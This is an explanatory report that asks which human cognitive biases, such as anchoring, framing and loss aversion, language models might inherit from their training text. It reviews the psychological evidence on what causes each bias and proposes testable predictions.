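# Which human cognitive biases language models inherit from text

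## What is being predicted, and the first argument on each side

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment or choice from a stated standard, such as logic, probability or consistency. Psychologists have described dozens of them in people since the 1970s. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns to predict how a passage continues by training on a very large amount of text. People wrote most of that text, so researchers have asked which human biases a model inherits from it.

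One possible answer sorts the biases by what causes them in people. Some seem to come from word associations and how a question is worded. Others seem to come from feelings or the state of the body, as when a hungry shopper buys more food than the week requires. A language model has no body and learns from text, so one might expect it to show the first kind and lack the second. This is a hypothesis, not an established taxonomy, but it is useful because experiments can show it to be wrong.

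### What makes a judgment biased

In a memory experiment, a person who claims to remember a word that was not on the list has clearly made a mistake. *Rationality and the illusion of choice* explains that experimenters who study judgment and decision making, by contrast, need a normative theory, a theory of how people ought to reason, before they can call an answer wrong, and that such theories come from outside psychology, mostly from economics and mathematics. A bias therefore exists relative to a standard, and someone who rejects the standard may reject the bias too.

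For some biases, the standard gives a correct answer. Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, describes a slot machine that pays out about one time in ten. A player who has just won three times in a row still has about one chance in ten on the next play, and anyone who thinks the streak has changed the odds commits the gambler's fallacy. Other biases have no single right answer, so the researcher gives two groups the same problem with one difference that ought not to matter, and the gap between their answers is the bias.

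Anchoring is the pull of a number on a later estimate. For example, someone selling a used car asks a high price in the hope that it will raise the buyer's own valuation. An asking price may also be evidence of what the car is worth, so Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), used a number unrelated to the question. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. They then asked the subjects to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose wheel showed 10, and 45 in the group whose wheel showed 65.

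Framing is the effect of describing the same facts in different words. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) gives the example of a patient who may prefer a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent mortality rate, although the two rates are equivalent.

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. A loss-averse person may turn down a coin toss that wins £11 on heads and loses £10 on tails. Researchers write the weight as λ. In the simplest version, a person accepts an even-odds bet to win G or lose L only when G is greater than λ × L. A λ of 1 means equal weight, and a person with a λ of 2 will risk £10 only for an even chance of winning more than £20. The idea comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value uncertain outcomes. The theory also holds that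 sensitivity falls as the amounts grow, so that winning £200 counts for less than twice as much as winning £100 (summarised in Marks and Vollberg, 2026, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*).

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) argue in *Mimicry Without Understanding* that loss aversion is an error because gaining and losing the same sum of money should matter equally, especially when the stakes are small and nothing else depends on them. They also note that researchers still dispute whether people are loss averse on average. The loss-aversion coefficient λ is therefore a less settled standard for judging a model than the gambler's fallacy.

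In a mood effect, a manager who has had good news that morning gives a middling job applicant a higher mark than they would have on a bad day. The manager violates the standard of consistency, because the applicant is no better.

A bias is associative here if researchers attribute it to word associations, to wording or to what a cue brings to mind. It is affective if they attribute it to felt or anticipated emotion, and bodily if they attribute it to a physical state such as hunger, fatigue or arousal. The causes are often in dispute. Tversky and Kahneman drew a related distinction in 1974, when they separated the biases in their article from motivational effects such as wishful thinking.

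This report is about cognitive biases, not prejudice in the ordinary sense. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) also separates cognitive biases in language models from cultural, ethnic and gender biases, which have received far more attention.

*Stars, Stripes, and Silicon* (Torrielli, 2024) argues that language models have no cognitive biases because they have no cognition, and that whatever looks like one is a "language bias" from the training data. But the definition above covers only judgments, choices and standards, and does not require a mind. If a model's estimates shift toward an arbitrary number, they depart from the standard whether or not the model thinks. The objection's remaining claim, that the pattern comes from language, is what the sorting predicts for at least some biases.

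### How a language model is trained

Training begins with pretraining, which *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes in nontechnical language. The developers collect trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, mostly from web pages but also from books, academic papers and computer code. At each position in a text, the training procedure hides what comes next, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. In Barolo's example, the model might give 8 per cent to "participants" and 6 per cent to "women" after the words "The study found that". The procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually followed more probable. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is already in the text. The adjustment favours whatever people tend to write, whether or not it is true or sensible.

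The result is a base model, which has had only pretraining. It continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may produce an answer or more questions of the same kind, as on a page of exercises.

Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of instructions with good responses. In the classic procedure, people then rank several of the model's answers to the same request, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. Newer methods can skip the second network and learn directly from the preferred and rejected answers. It matters who does the ranking. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists several limits of the best-known early version of the classic procedure, including that the rankers were a narrow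 group who worked almost entirely in English.

So "from text alone" strictly describes only a base model. An assistant has also learned from human approval, which can introduce biases of its own. If raters like cautious answers about money, the assistant may become cautious about money even if web text is not. Post-training can also remove a pattern learned in pretraining. Barolo adds that many current models have also learned from images, audio and video.

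The phrase is an idealisation even for base models. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, acknowledge that developers often mix instructions and worked answers into the pretraining data, sometimes on purpose, and that the data also includes text written by other programs.

A base model is the purest case of learning from text, but it is also the hardest case in which to call anything an error. Chan and colleagues compare it to a program trained to tell malignant tumours from benign ones. If that program is worse at guessing the sex of older patients, this shows little about bias, because it was never meant to guess sex. A base model is meant to produce plausible text. Textbooks print wrong answers in order to correct them on the next line, so a wrong answer may be an excellent continuation. Chan and colleagues conclude that researchers should prefer post-trained models when looking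 for reasoning errors, and should not assume that findings from base models carry over.

That argument seems right for tasks with a correct answer, but it is weaker where the bias is a difference between two conditions. If a base model's continuations contain higher estimates after a high number than after a low one, the model has learned a regularity, even if it makes no sense to say that it tried to estimate and failed. Base models can therefore help show where a pattern comes from, but tests on assistants are needed to show whether it spoils the answers people receive.

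### Why a model might lack human biases, and why it might have them

Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) gave the clearest early statement of the problem in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, a study of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. They first asked ChatGPT whether it would show biases such as anchoring. The reply was that it would not, because such biases belong to human thought and emotion, but that patterns in the training data might produce something similar. This reply outlines both of the arguments that Suri and colleagues go on to develop, although a chatbot's account of itself is poor evidence of how it works.

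The argument for absence is that language models lack what causes the biases in people. Long-standing theories attribute framing effects largely to loss aversion. People who see a drug's mortality rate think of a loss, which weighs more than the matching gain would, so they rate the drug lower than they would if they saw its survival rate. Suri and colleagues describe loss aversion as a cognitive and affective tendency that a language model is incapable of having. A model should therefore show no framing effect, and they suggest that similar reasoning applies to other decision effects. This reasoning works only if nothing besides the proposed cause can produce the effect.

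Their argument for presence gives another way a model could acquire a bias. In people, words call up concepts, and concepts lead to words. For example, someone reads about a mortality rate, feels averse to it, and writes something wary. The text then contains the phrase about mortality and the wary response, but it may not mention the feeling. If the phrase and the response appear together often enough, a model that learns to predict one from the other will respond as if it had the feeling. Such a regularity can be called a trace in text, meaning a pattern in written language from which a model could learn a bias, whatever caused the bias in people.

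This second argument isn't limited to associative biases. The example that Suri and colleagues use depends on an emotion. Marks and Vollberg make the same point about feelings in general, noting that language models lack the biological machinery of affect but learn from text full of people reporting how things felt. Predicting that affective and bodily biases will be missing therefore requires an extra premise that emotions and bodily states alter judgment in ways that leave little trace in text, or a trace too irregular to learn. This is plausible for hunger, because people seldom record that they had missed lunch when they made a decision. It is much less plausible for regret or disappointment, which people write about constantly.

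### From the model back to people

Suri and colleagues also reason from models to people. If patterns in language are enough to produce a bias in a model, they argue, the same patterns might also cause the bias in people, at least in part, since people encounter them too. Psychologists had not generally counted language among the causes. This is a reasonable possibility, and Suri and colleagues call for experiments to test it.

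Finding a bias in a model that learned from text would show that the text contains enough information to reproduce the bias, but the model's behaviour alone would not show what causes the bias in people. For example, a model trained on restaurant reviews could learn that people who order the hottest curry go on to mention drinking a lot of water, but the diners drink it because of the chilli.

Suri and colleagues name two alternatives. First, words may only trigger other processes in people, such as the wish to save mental effort, and people would show no bias without those processes. The model and the person would then give the same answer for different reasons. Second, the model may have formed abstract concepts resembling those people use, so that it no longer depends on surface patterns of wording. Yechiam and Tarabeih add a cruder explanation, that a model may copy behaviour described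 in its training text, even when that behaviour is presented there as a mistake.

A language model and a person can make the same error for different reasons, as an example from Chan and colleagues shows. A hypothetical model follows only two rules. It picks the name that has appeared only once so far, then repeats the words that followed that name before. Given the premises "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner" and "Ann had lunch", it outputs "Sam made dinner", which is a valid conclusion. If the second premise is instead "Sam made dinner", the same rules produce "Ann had lunch", which is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. People commit this fallacy too, but nobody would explain their error by a rule about repeated names. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* gives the general reason, which is that people and language models are fundamentally different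 cognitive systems.

Showing that language drives a bias in people requires studying people, for instance by changing a problem's verbal associations while keeping its emotional weight the same. If a model lacks a bias, that would not prove that language plays no part in the human case, because the model may have lost the bias in post-training.

### A prediction that could fail

The prediction is that, on problems new to the model, irrelevant factors that sway people through wording or association will shift the model's answers in the same direction, but those that sway people through emotion or a bodily state will shift them weakly or not at all.

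Itzhak and colleagues describe a way to measure such shifts. They give a model a neutral version of a question and a version with the biasing element added, take the difference between its average answers, and scale the result to run from −1 to 1. A positive score means the answers shifted in the direction expected of people, a negative score means they shifted the other way, and a score near zero means there was no systematic shift. The prediction is that associative biases score clearly above zero and that affective and bodily ones stay close to it. "Weak" has to mean small compared with the human effect on the same task, because with enough trials almost any difference becomes detectable.

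The prediction would be weakened if models lacked or reversed an associative bias that is robust in people, or if they showed an affective bias at roughly human strength. It would also be weakened if scores varied so much between models, or with small changes of wording, that knowing the cause of a bias in people didn't help predict whether a model would have it. A single exception would weaken the prediction only a little, but several would make sorting biases by their cause useless. Results from famous problems should count for less on either side, since the problem and its published answer may have been in the model's training data.

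The hardest cases to sort involve emotion conveyed by text. For example, a model might read a sad story and then judge risks more pessimistically, as people might. If that effect could be called associative just because the story is a string of words, so could any effect in a text-only model, and every possible result would count as a success for the sorting. So researchers have to label each bias by its cause in people, using experiments on people, before anyone looks at what the model does.

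## Sorting human biases by what causes them

Someone might turn down a favourable bet because they fear losing, because of how the offer was worded, or because they got the arithmetic wrong, and an experimenter can't tell which from the refusal alone. To classify a bias as associative, affective or bodily, psychologists have to change or measure one suspected cause and see whether the bias changes with it. Some of their methods give stronger evidence than others, and they still disagree about what causes several famous biases.

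### What each kind of evidence can show

Priming is the usual evidence that a bias is associative. In priming, meeting one thing changes the response to the next. For example, people recognise a word faster just after reading a related one. If an experimenter can enlarge or shrink a bias by changing what a cue brings to mind, while the facts and the stakes stay the same, association must be part of the cause. Feeling could be part of the cause too, because a word like "tumour" brings dread to mind along with other words.

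The same reaction can be both emotional and learned by association. *Conditioned associations and economic decision biases* describes a Pavlovian system in the brain that learns which situations predict good or bad outcomes and triggers inborn reactions to them, such as approach or withdrawal. For example, someone might shrink from the word "lose" because losing has hurt before. A fair test would remove the feeling, keep the association, and check whether the bias remains, but few experiments on people separate the two that cleanly.

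Physiological measures record the body's responses during a decision. Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010) report in *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion* that people's skin conducts electricity better, a sign of arousal, when the wording of a choice stresses losses rather than wins. Researchers also use brain scans, looking especially at the amygdala, a small structure in each temporal lobe that they often associate with fear. Such measures show that an emotion accompanied a choice, but not that it caused the choice. For example, a driver's heart may race after braking for a child, but the racing heart didn't cause the braking.

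Brain damage gives better evidence of cause. If patients who have lost a brain structure also lack a bias, the structure was probably necessary for it. But such patients are rare, the damage often spreads, and other regions may take over the lost function. It can also be hard to tell what a patient has lost. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* recounts a 1994 experiment by Bechara and colleagues, whose patients had damage low in the middle of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. In a card game, they kept choosing decks that lost money overall. They might have been too keen on rewards, indifferent to punishments or insensitive to later consequences. The experimenters needed a second version of the game, with immediate punishments and delayed rewards, to choose between these explanations. The patients still preferred the bad decks, which indifference to punishment would not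 predict.

Researchers can also alter a healthy brain for a few minutes. *Noninvasive stimulation of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex modulates rationality of human decision-making* reports that framing effects were smaller under a weak current meant to excite the same region than under one meant to inhibit it. The paper attributes the difference to negative emotion having less influence. That is plausible, but the region also seems to represent how much an option is worth, so the current may have changed that valuation without affecting emotion.

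The most direct way to test whether emotion causes a bias is to induce an emotion in randomly assigned participants, with a film or a set of pictures, and then give them an unrelated task. Charpentier, De Martino and colleagues (2015), in *Emotion-induced loss aversion and striatal-amygdala coupling in low-anxious individuals*, showed people emotional or neutral primes before each gamble, and the emotional ones raised loss aversion only in people with low anxiety. *Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking* reports that these two unpleasant emotions can shift choices in opposite directions, at least when the problem describes gains, so a prediction about "bad mood" is too vague to test. Even if an induced emotion changes a choice, that doesn't show that emotion produces the bias in a calm person.

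### The second-language effect

Keysar, Hayakawa and An reported in *The Foreign-Language Effect* (2012) that bilinguals were cautious about gains and willing to gamble over losses when they read a problem in their native language. This framing effect disappeared when the problem was in a foreign language.

The team also tested students with real money. Each student received fifteen one-dollar bills and could either keep each dollar or stake it on a coin toss that could win them an extra $1.50. Anyone with a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) below 1.5 should accept every time. The students took the bet 54 per cent of the time in English and 71 per cent in Spanish, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Using a Foreign Language Helps Decision-Making*. Hayakawa's explanation was that a foreign language has less emotional resonance. If so, any bias that shrinks in a second language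 would be a candidate for the affective class, and psychologists would have a simple test for sorting biases.

Later work makes that test look unreliable. *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making* lists biases that other researchers have found to shrink in a foreign language. Some are what an emotional account would predict, such as framing and the aversions to loss, risk and ambiguity. But the list also includes magical thinking, the illusion that one event causes another, and the hot-hand fallacy (the belief that a player on a streak will keep scoring), and none of these three is an obvious product of fear. The University of Chicago's *All research* page offers an explanation of the hot-hand result based on intention instead. People usually commit this fallacy only when they think someone is producing the streak on purpose, and they give less weight to intentions in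 a foreign language.

Direct measurements of emotion also give the emotional account little support. *Why Should We Study the Foreign Language Effect* reviews studies in which people were sometimes less aroused in their second language, but the drop in arousal did not predict the change in their decisions. One exception is a study of moral dilemmas in which people used fewer emotional words in their second language, and this predicted their shift towards judging by outcomes. Critics objected that vocabulary is only a proxy for feeling.

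Another possibility is that a foreign language makes people think more carefully. *A Blind Spot in Research on Foreign Language Effects* notes that researchers have often described framing as a contest between quick, emotional processes and slow, deliberate ones. On that account, strengthening the deliberate processes would reduce the bias even if the emotion stayed just as strong. If a bias shrinks in a second language, then, it is sensitive to how people process the problem, but the shrinkage is only weak evidence that emotion causes the bias.

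### Rival explanations of anchoring

Anchoring is well established. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, estimates the typical gap between high-anchor and low-anchor groups at about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. The effect is weaker, and perhaps absent, when people happen to see a number without being asked to compare anything with it.

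The oldest explanation of anchoring is insufficient adjustment. A person asked for the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, the freezing point of water, and move down. They quickly check whether each new value is plausible and stop at the first one that is. If anything from −15°C to −35°C seems plausible, they will answer near −15°C, the end of the range closest to the anchor.

Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) turned this into a formula in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*. Suppose each step covers a distance s and takes a time p, and the person has the stamina for n steps. After a time t, the estimate has moved s × ⌊t/p⌋ from the anchor, up to a maximum of s × n, where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. People with less time should therefore stay closer to the anchor.

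Four preregistered studies with 898 participants found no such effect of time. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint that was either double or half the true length. Estimates were on average 1,567 kilometres longer after high hints than after low ones, and a two-minute limit did not significantly change this gap. People with the time limit worked about twice as fast but did not report feeling more hurried, which weakens the test. Still, a strong effect would probably have appeared in at least one of the four different designs.

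Strack and Mussweiler's *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997) proposed that anchoring is a special case of priming. Asking whether a river is longer or shorter than 5,000 kilometres makes people consider whether it might be about that long, so they think of facts that fit, such as a wide delta or a famous steamboat route. Those facts are still easy to recall when a second question asks for their own estimate. If this account, known as selective accessibility, is right, the anchor should have less influence when the facts it brings to mind don't apply to the second question, and the paper's first study supported this. Bahník and Strack's *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* (2016) tested another consequence, that the comparison should add nothing if the second question would have brought the same facts to mind anyway. It found that such overlap does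 undermine anchoring.

Other experimenters have since repeatedly failed to find the patterns that selective accessibility predicts. Röseler and colleagues consider the account falsified. That may be a little strong given the supporting results, but the account is less well regarded than it was around 2000.

Frederick and Mochon's theory of scale distortion holds that an anchor changes how people interpret the numbers on a scale, while their idea of the object stays the same. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) illustrates this with a giraffe. A person may think 1,000 pounds is a reasonable weight for a giraffe. After thinking about a much smaller number, they still picture the same giraffe, but 1,000 pounds seems heavier, so they lower their estimate. In support of the theory, an estimate for one object shifts the next estimate for a different object on the same scale, but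 does not affect related judgments on other scales. *Anchoring without scale distortion* challenges the theory. Mussweiler's 2001 finding that an anchor still influenced estimates a week later is also hard for the theory to explain, since people had presumably seen many other numbers by then.

Röseler and colleagues also found that anchoring disappeared when people answered on a visual scale or by choosing between two options. This fits scale distortion better than the other two accounts, because the answers contained no numbers for the anchor to distort. However, the experiments were not designed to test this.

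Selective accessibility and scale distortion would both make anchoring an associative bias, if that category includes the effects of a cue. Insufficient adjustment would make it a shortcut in calculation. None of the three explanations requires an emotion or a body, so whichever is right, anchoring is a reasonable test of what a model can inherit without either.

### Framing: feeling, wording and implication

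Framing covers more than one phenomenon. In attribute framing, a description changes how people rate a single thing, as when shoppers prefer beef labelled 80 per cent lean to the same beef labelled 20 per cent fat. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports that most researchers explain this by association, because a positive label calls up positive thoughts. Recent work also suggests that the effect comes more from thought than from feeling. The effect shrinks or disappears once people have tried the product.

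Risky-choice framing is harder to explain. In Tversky and Kahneman's (1981) problem, a disease threatens 600 people. About 75 per cent of participants preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. When the same options were described as 400 certain deaths or a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, about 75 per cent chose the gamble. Kühberger estimates the effect at around 0.6 standard deviations, roughly the difference between 36 and 64 per cent of people choosing an option.

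In prospect theory, this reversal comes from the curve of the value function, which makes each additional life count for less than the one before. Writers often attribute it to loss aversion, but the arithmetic doesn't support that. In the theory's standard version, a gain of x has the value x^0.88 and a loss of x has the value −λ × x^0.88, where λ represents loss aversion. Saving 200 people is then worth about 106, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so the certain option has the higher value. For the deaths, the certain loss comes to about −195λ and the gamble to about −186λ, so the gamble has the higher value. Because λ multiplies both sides, the reversal would occur even in someone with no loss aversion.

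The case for emotion rests partly on a 2006 brain-scanning study by De Martino and colleagues. Participants received, say, €50 and chose between a gamble and a sure amount, which was described either as "keep €10" or as "lose €40". According to the summary in *Guilt emotion and decision-making under uncertainty*, the amygdala was more active when people took the sure amount in the "keep" version or gambled in the "lose" version. People who resisted the framing had more activity in part of the prefrontal cortex.

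Talmi and colleagues then gave the same task to twin sisters with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare condition that had destroyed the amygdala on both sides. If the amygdala causes the framing effect, the sisters should not have shown it. But they gambled 15 and 18 per cent more often when the wording mentioned losses, compared with about 23 per cent in the control group, and this difference is well within normal variation. The sisters were somewhat more willing to gamble in general, so the damage may have changed their attitude to risk without changing the framing effect. Other brain regions may also have taken over the amygdala's role, since the disease is present from birth. Kühberger reviewed later brain studies and found them too contradictory to settle what causes the framing effect.

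Changes to the wording have taught researchers more. In the disease problem, the certain option is incomplete: it mentions the 200 people who will be saved and leaves out the other 400. The gamble mentions both outcomes. When experimenters complete the certain option, so that it reads "200 people saved and 400 people not saved", the effect disappears. This is awkward for prospect theory, since the outcomes and the word "saved" are the same as before. But several other explanations can claim it:

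- An emotional explanation is that "200 saved" is purely good news, and mentioning the 400 spoils it.
- In fuzzy-trace theory, people reduce the numbers to a gist. "Some people are saved" beats "some people are saved or nobody is", and the fuller wording blurs the contrast.
- David Mandel has argued that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". The matching option, in which 400 people will die, then means at least 400 deaths. On this reading the two descriptions are not equivalent, and preferring the first isn't an error. Mentioning all 600 people rules the reading out.

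Sher and McKenzie add that a speaker's choice of words carries information. People tend to describe a cup as half full if it was empty before or if they expected less in it. Similarly, someone who reports that 200 people will be saved implies that this is better than expected. A listener who infers this is using evidence sensibly. The standard of consistency applies only to descriptions that convey the same information, so if this explains much of the effect, risky-choice framing is hardly a bias by that standard.

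At least one effect similar to the framing effect doesn't depend on language or hints from a speaker, because starlings show it. Marsh and Kacelnik, whose work Kühberger describes, taught starlings to expect either one food pellet or seven, then had them choose between a certain four pellets and an even chance of two or six. Four pellets are a gain for a bird that expects one and a loss for a bird that expects seven, and the birds' choices shifted much as people's do. It is doubtful that this is the framing effect itself, since the experimenters changed what the birds expected, not how the food was described.

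Kühberger concludes that risky-choice framing has no single cause. That seems right, so a language model's result on the disease problem will be hard to attribute to either category of cause.

### Is loss aversion emotional, and is it typical?

The strongest single result suggesting that loss aversion has an emotional cause comes from a 2010 study in which De Martino and colleagues tested two patients with amygdala damage on both sides. *Deciding for Future Selves Reduces Loss Aversion* describes the patients as showing a dramatic absence of loss aversion but responding normally to the size of a reward. They could evidently tell a better bet from a worse one, but they didn't give losses extra weight.

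Other evidence is mixed. *The Functional and Structural Neural Basis of Individual Differences in Loss Aversion* (Canessa and Motterlini, 2013) contrasts the evidence from the patients with a 2007 scanning study by Tom and colleagues, which found no activity specific to losses. The regions that respond to gains became less active when people faced a loss, and this drop was steeper in people who were more loss averse. The study detected no involvement of the amygdala. But people who deliberately regulate their emotions show less loss aversion and a weaker amygdala response to losses. This result seems the most useful for sorting biases by cause because it comes from changing the emotion in healthy people, though regulating an emotion also means thinking about the bet differently.

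Together, the two patient studies suggest that loss aversion and the framing effect have different causes, since amygdala damage removed loss aversion but left the framing effect intact. The evidence is weak because the studies included only four patients in all, but it agrees with the arithmetic above, in which λ cancels out of the disease problem.

Researchers also disagree about how much loss aversion there is to explain. Brown, Imai and colleagues' *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.955. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart's meta-analysis found only 1.31. Part of the disagreement is about the bets that experimenters offer. Lejarraga and Hertwig describe experiments in which loss aversion appeared when gains went up to $40 and losses up to $20, but disappeared when both had the same range. In the first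 case, a $20 loss is the largest possible loss, while a $20 gain is only around the middle of the range of gains. They also cite Yechiam and Hochman's review of 24 studies that offered equal chances of winning and losing the same amount, only four of which found loss aversion.

Measured loss aversion also depends on who takes part. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) offered a representative sample of 1,000 Americans an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. The bet loses a dollar on average, so nobody should accept it unless their λ is below 10/12, or about 0.83. Sixty per cent accepted, compared with 28 per cent of students at the University of Pittsburgh. Economists had predicted 30 per cent for the general population and 31 per cent for the students. Most of the Americans turned down a good bet that involved no loss, so a fondness for gambling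 alone doesn't explain the result. Chapman and colleagues estimate that about half of the US population is loss tolerant, meaning that they give gains more weight than losses.

Defenders of loss aversion have answered some of this criticism. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* found that loss aversion declined only slightly when the stakes were small, whereas critics thought it would vanish. Among the critics, Gal and Rucker go furthest. They conclude that current evidence does not support the general principle that losses loom larger than gains, as quoted by Collins in *The case against loss aversion*. The position of Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, fits the evidence best. They measured each person's attitude to gains and losses, then studied how that person worked or traded goods. These attitudes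 varied widely and helped to predict how people responded to the experiment.

Researchers therefore have no agreed human figure to compare a model with. A model with a λ of 1.3 would seem only weakly loss averse compared with the mean of 1.955, but more loss averse than about half of American adults.

### Hunger, fatigue and stress

The most famous evidence for a bodily bias comes from parole hearings. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported in 2011 that Israeli judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. After a food break, the rate returned to about 65 per cent. Many readers concluded that judges deny parole more often when they are hungry or tired.

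Critics soon pointed out that the cases did not come up in random order. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard found that the boards tried to finish one prison's cases before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer, who seldom win parole, usually came last. Glöckner later showed in simulations that sensible planning could produce part of the pattern. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will refuse more prisoners then. The original study didn't measure the judges' hunger or fatigue. The fall in favourable rulings from 65 per cent to almost zero is also far larger than psychologists normally see from such a mild state, so the result is a poor basis for a general claim about hunger.

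Laboratory work on stress has better measurements. *Stress effects on framed decisions* put some participants under acute stress and confirmed it with saliva measures, including higher levels of the hormone cortisol. Stress affected decisions about gains differently from decisions about losses. The stressed participants also felt worse. Changing the body usually changes mood too, so bodily biases are even harder to separate from affective ones than affective biases are from associative ones.

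### Errors that any learner might make

A bias is computational here if researchers attribute it to limits on time, memory, calculation or knowledge. Such limits can cause errors without any feeling or misleading association. A person who runs out of time, forgets a figure or has never learned a fact will get things wrong, and so will any other learner with the same limits. Without this class, every bias that a model shares with people would look inherited from text, even when the same limits might have caused it in both.

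This class is risky because limited capacity can be used to explain any error. Korteling, Brouwer and Toet (2018), in *A Neural Network Framework for Cognitive Bias*, object that psychologists infer limited capacity from people's errors and then use it to explain those errors. They also point out that some biases involve using more information. In the conjunction fallacy, people may find "a rise in the oil price led to a 30 per cent fall in consumption" more probable than "consumption fell by 30 per cent". The first statement can't be more probable, because it includes the second and adds a cause.

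Varying the capacity avoids the circularity. Röseler and colleagues did this for anchoring and found no effect on the bias. For framing, Kühberger reports that the effect tends to grow under time pressure and shrink when people have to deliberate, but that people's general thinking style doesn't consistently predict their susceptibility. For loss aversion, Chapman and colleagues found the opposite of what limited capacity would predict, since people in their sample with higher cognitive ability were more loss averse.

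Korteling and colleagues propose their own taxonomy, based on how networks of neurons work. They attribute superstition and the conjunction fallacy to the brain's tendency to associate things that occur together. They attribute belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, to the brain's preference for information compatible with what it already holds. In their account, anchoring occurs because the brain cannot simply delete what it has taken in, and overconfidence occurs because the brain focuses on what is in front of it, so people don't notice the information they lack. A later paper, *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, adds a second group of causes, which are products of evolution.

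Emotion hardly appears in this scheme. Economists usually explain the endowment effect, in which owners demand more for an object than they would pay to acquire it, by loss aversion. Korteling and colleagues explain it by the retention of information, as they do anchoring. They attribute the sunk-cost fallacy, carrying on with a failing project because of what one has already spent, to a preference for consistency, as they do belief bias. They also suggest that such principles apply to all neural networks, and mention computer programs that had picked up cultural stereotypes from text. If they are right, a model could show these biases even if the text it learned from held no trace of emotion. But their paper is an argument without new experiments, and they allow a bias to have several causes, so the scheme is more useful for suggesting alternative explanations than for ruling them out.

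### A classification to test

The table below gives the predictions based on this evidence. An asterisk marks a bias whose class is in dispute. For those biases, the prediction follows the cause listed first, so that the sorting can still be proved wrong. As before, "weak" means small compared with the human effect. The entry for ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones, is among the least certain, because the main evidence for it here is that the bias shrinks when people use a second language.

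| Bias | Proposed cause in people | Strength of the human evidence | Prediction for a text-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring* | Associative: what the number brings to mind, or how it distorts the scale. Or computational: adjustment stops early | Very strong for the effect; every explanation has serious failures | Clear |
| Conjunction fallacy | Associative: a coherent story feels more probable | Well-known effect; cause argued mainly from theory | Clear |
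| Belief bias | Associative: conclusions that fit existing beliefs seem valid | Well-known effect; cause argued mainly from theory | Clear |
| Stereotyping | Associative: a group brings certain traits to mind | Well-known effect; cause argued mainly from theory | Clear |
| Attribute framing | Associative: a positive or negative label evokes matching thoughts | Good for the effect; moderate for the cause | Clear |
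| Overconfidence | Computational: people don't notice what they don't know | Well-known effect; cause argued mainly from theory | Clear |
| Risky-choice framing* | Affective: certain losses repel and certain gains attract. Or associative: wording and what it implies | Strong for the effect; mixed for every cause | Weak or absent |
| Loss aversion* | Affective: losses hurt more. Or an artefact of the bets offered | Mean λ near 2 in the largest meta-analysis, but about half of US adults are loss tolerant; lesion evidence from two patients | Weak or absent |
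| Endowment effect* | Affective: giving something up feels like a loss. Or associative: retained information about the object | Moderate for a link with attitudes to loss | Weak or absent |
| Sunk-cost fallacy* | Affective: reluctance to accept a loss. Or associative: consistency with past choices | Thin for either cause | Weak or absent |
| Ambiguity aversion* | Affective: unease about unknown odds. Or computational: too little knowledge to judge them | Thin for either cause | Weak or absent |
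| Mood effects on risk | Affective: an unrelated emotion carries over | Experimental, but the direction varies with the emotion and the person | Weak or absent |
| Acute stress effects on risk* | Bodily: the stress response. Or affective: the bad mood that comes with it | Moderate for an effect; the two causes are hard to separate | Weak or absent |
| Hunger or fatigue effects* | Bodily: lack of food or rest. Or an artefact of the order of cases | Weak; critics have undermined the best-known study | Absent |

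## How a bias can pass from people to a model

The predictions in the table are based on what causes each bias in people. A model is trained only on what people wrote and, later, on how they rated its answers, not on those causes, so it can inherit a bias only if the bias left a trace in that material. Some routes could pass on almost any human bias, whatever its cause, while others could pass on only a few. A model may also make a human error that it didn't learn from people.

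### Word associations

The simplest trace of a bias in text is which words occur near each other. Before modern language models, researchers studied this with word vectors. A word vector is a list of a few hundred numbers that a program computes from the words found near a given word in a large body of text. "Doctor" and "surgeon" occur near similar words, so their vectors point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

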